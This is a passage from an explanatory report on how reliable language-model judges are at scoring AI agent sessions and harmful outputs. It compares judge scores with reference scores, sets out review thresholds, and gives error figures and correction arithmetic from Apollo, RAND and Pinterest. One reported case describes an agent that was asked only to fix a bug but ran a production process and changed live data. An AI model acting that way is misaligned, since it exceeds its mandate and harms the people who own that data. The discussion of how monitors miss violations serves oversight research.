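Some models clearly scored higher than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores, while Claude models gave lower ones, often because they recognised a violation but treated it as minor. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually scored the same session higher than the other judges did, but their average scores were still at or below the reference. The table shows two of Apollo's examples. In the first, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process and changed live data. In the second, an agent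 saved a website token that was designed to be public.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a score of 7 triggers human review, three of these judges would flag the production run and four would not. For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, lowering the threshold to 5 would catch the production run without flagging the token session. No threshold or offset would separate the two sessions for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which gave both the same score. These two examples show that the gap from the reference can change in size and direction, but they are too few to establish any model's average bias. Apollo also notes that a model can score minor failures too high and serious ones too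 low.

The reference scores come from other language models, which were told which failure the researchers had inserted and reviewed each case in several stages. These scores matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. They may still be biased, so Apollo advises treating the results as relative.

### Correcting the rate or improving the judge

A better prompt or model can sometimes remove more error than a correction could. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested rubric graders on HarmBench outputs. Three people had labelled each output, and their labels summed to a score from 0 to 3. The table shows each grader's mean absolute error as a percentage of that range.

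| Grader | Original rubric | Rubric rewritten by a model | Rubric split into parts | Automatically tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 52.4% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4% | 43.6% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% | 43.7% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6% | 43.7% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
| Prometheus 13B | 34.6% | – | – | – |

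With the original rubric, every general-purpose model had less than half the error of Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. More elaborate prompts mostly made the graders worse. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had almost the same error, which suggests a fault in the rubric. Mean absolute error combines bias and scatter, so these figures don't show how much of the error an offset could have removed.

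Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which judge needs improving and how. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), another RAND project, tested judges on 32 edited records of AI agents. Half the records contained violations. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 records correctly, but Opus missed five violations and raised one false alarm, while Gemini missed two violations and raised four false alarms.

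These samples are too small to support a correction. Using Opus's error rates, a judged rate of 10% corrects to 6%. If Opus had raised no false alarms on the 16 clean records, the corrected rate would be 15%, and if it had raised two, the rate would be below zero. When the same project changed only the layout of HarmBench outputs, the judges matched the expected label 50% to 62% of the time. They matched it only 68% of the time on exact copies, so layout explains only part of the problem. These samples were also small.

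When harms are rare, lowering a judge's false-alarm rate greatly reduces the labelling needed. Suppose the true harm rate is 1% and an evaluator wants a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. With the SARSteer judge's false-alarm rate of 13.7%, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs about 26,000 labelled harmless outputs, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of unlabelled outputs. Labelling a random sample without a judge would take only about 1,600 labels. If a better prompt cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the correction would need about 800 labelled harmless outputs.

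Pinterest combines the two approaches. It tunes its prompts to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable, and normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. If the measured rate suddenly rises, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before treating the rise as real. Pinterest also rechecks the judge against human labels after each model update.
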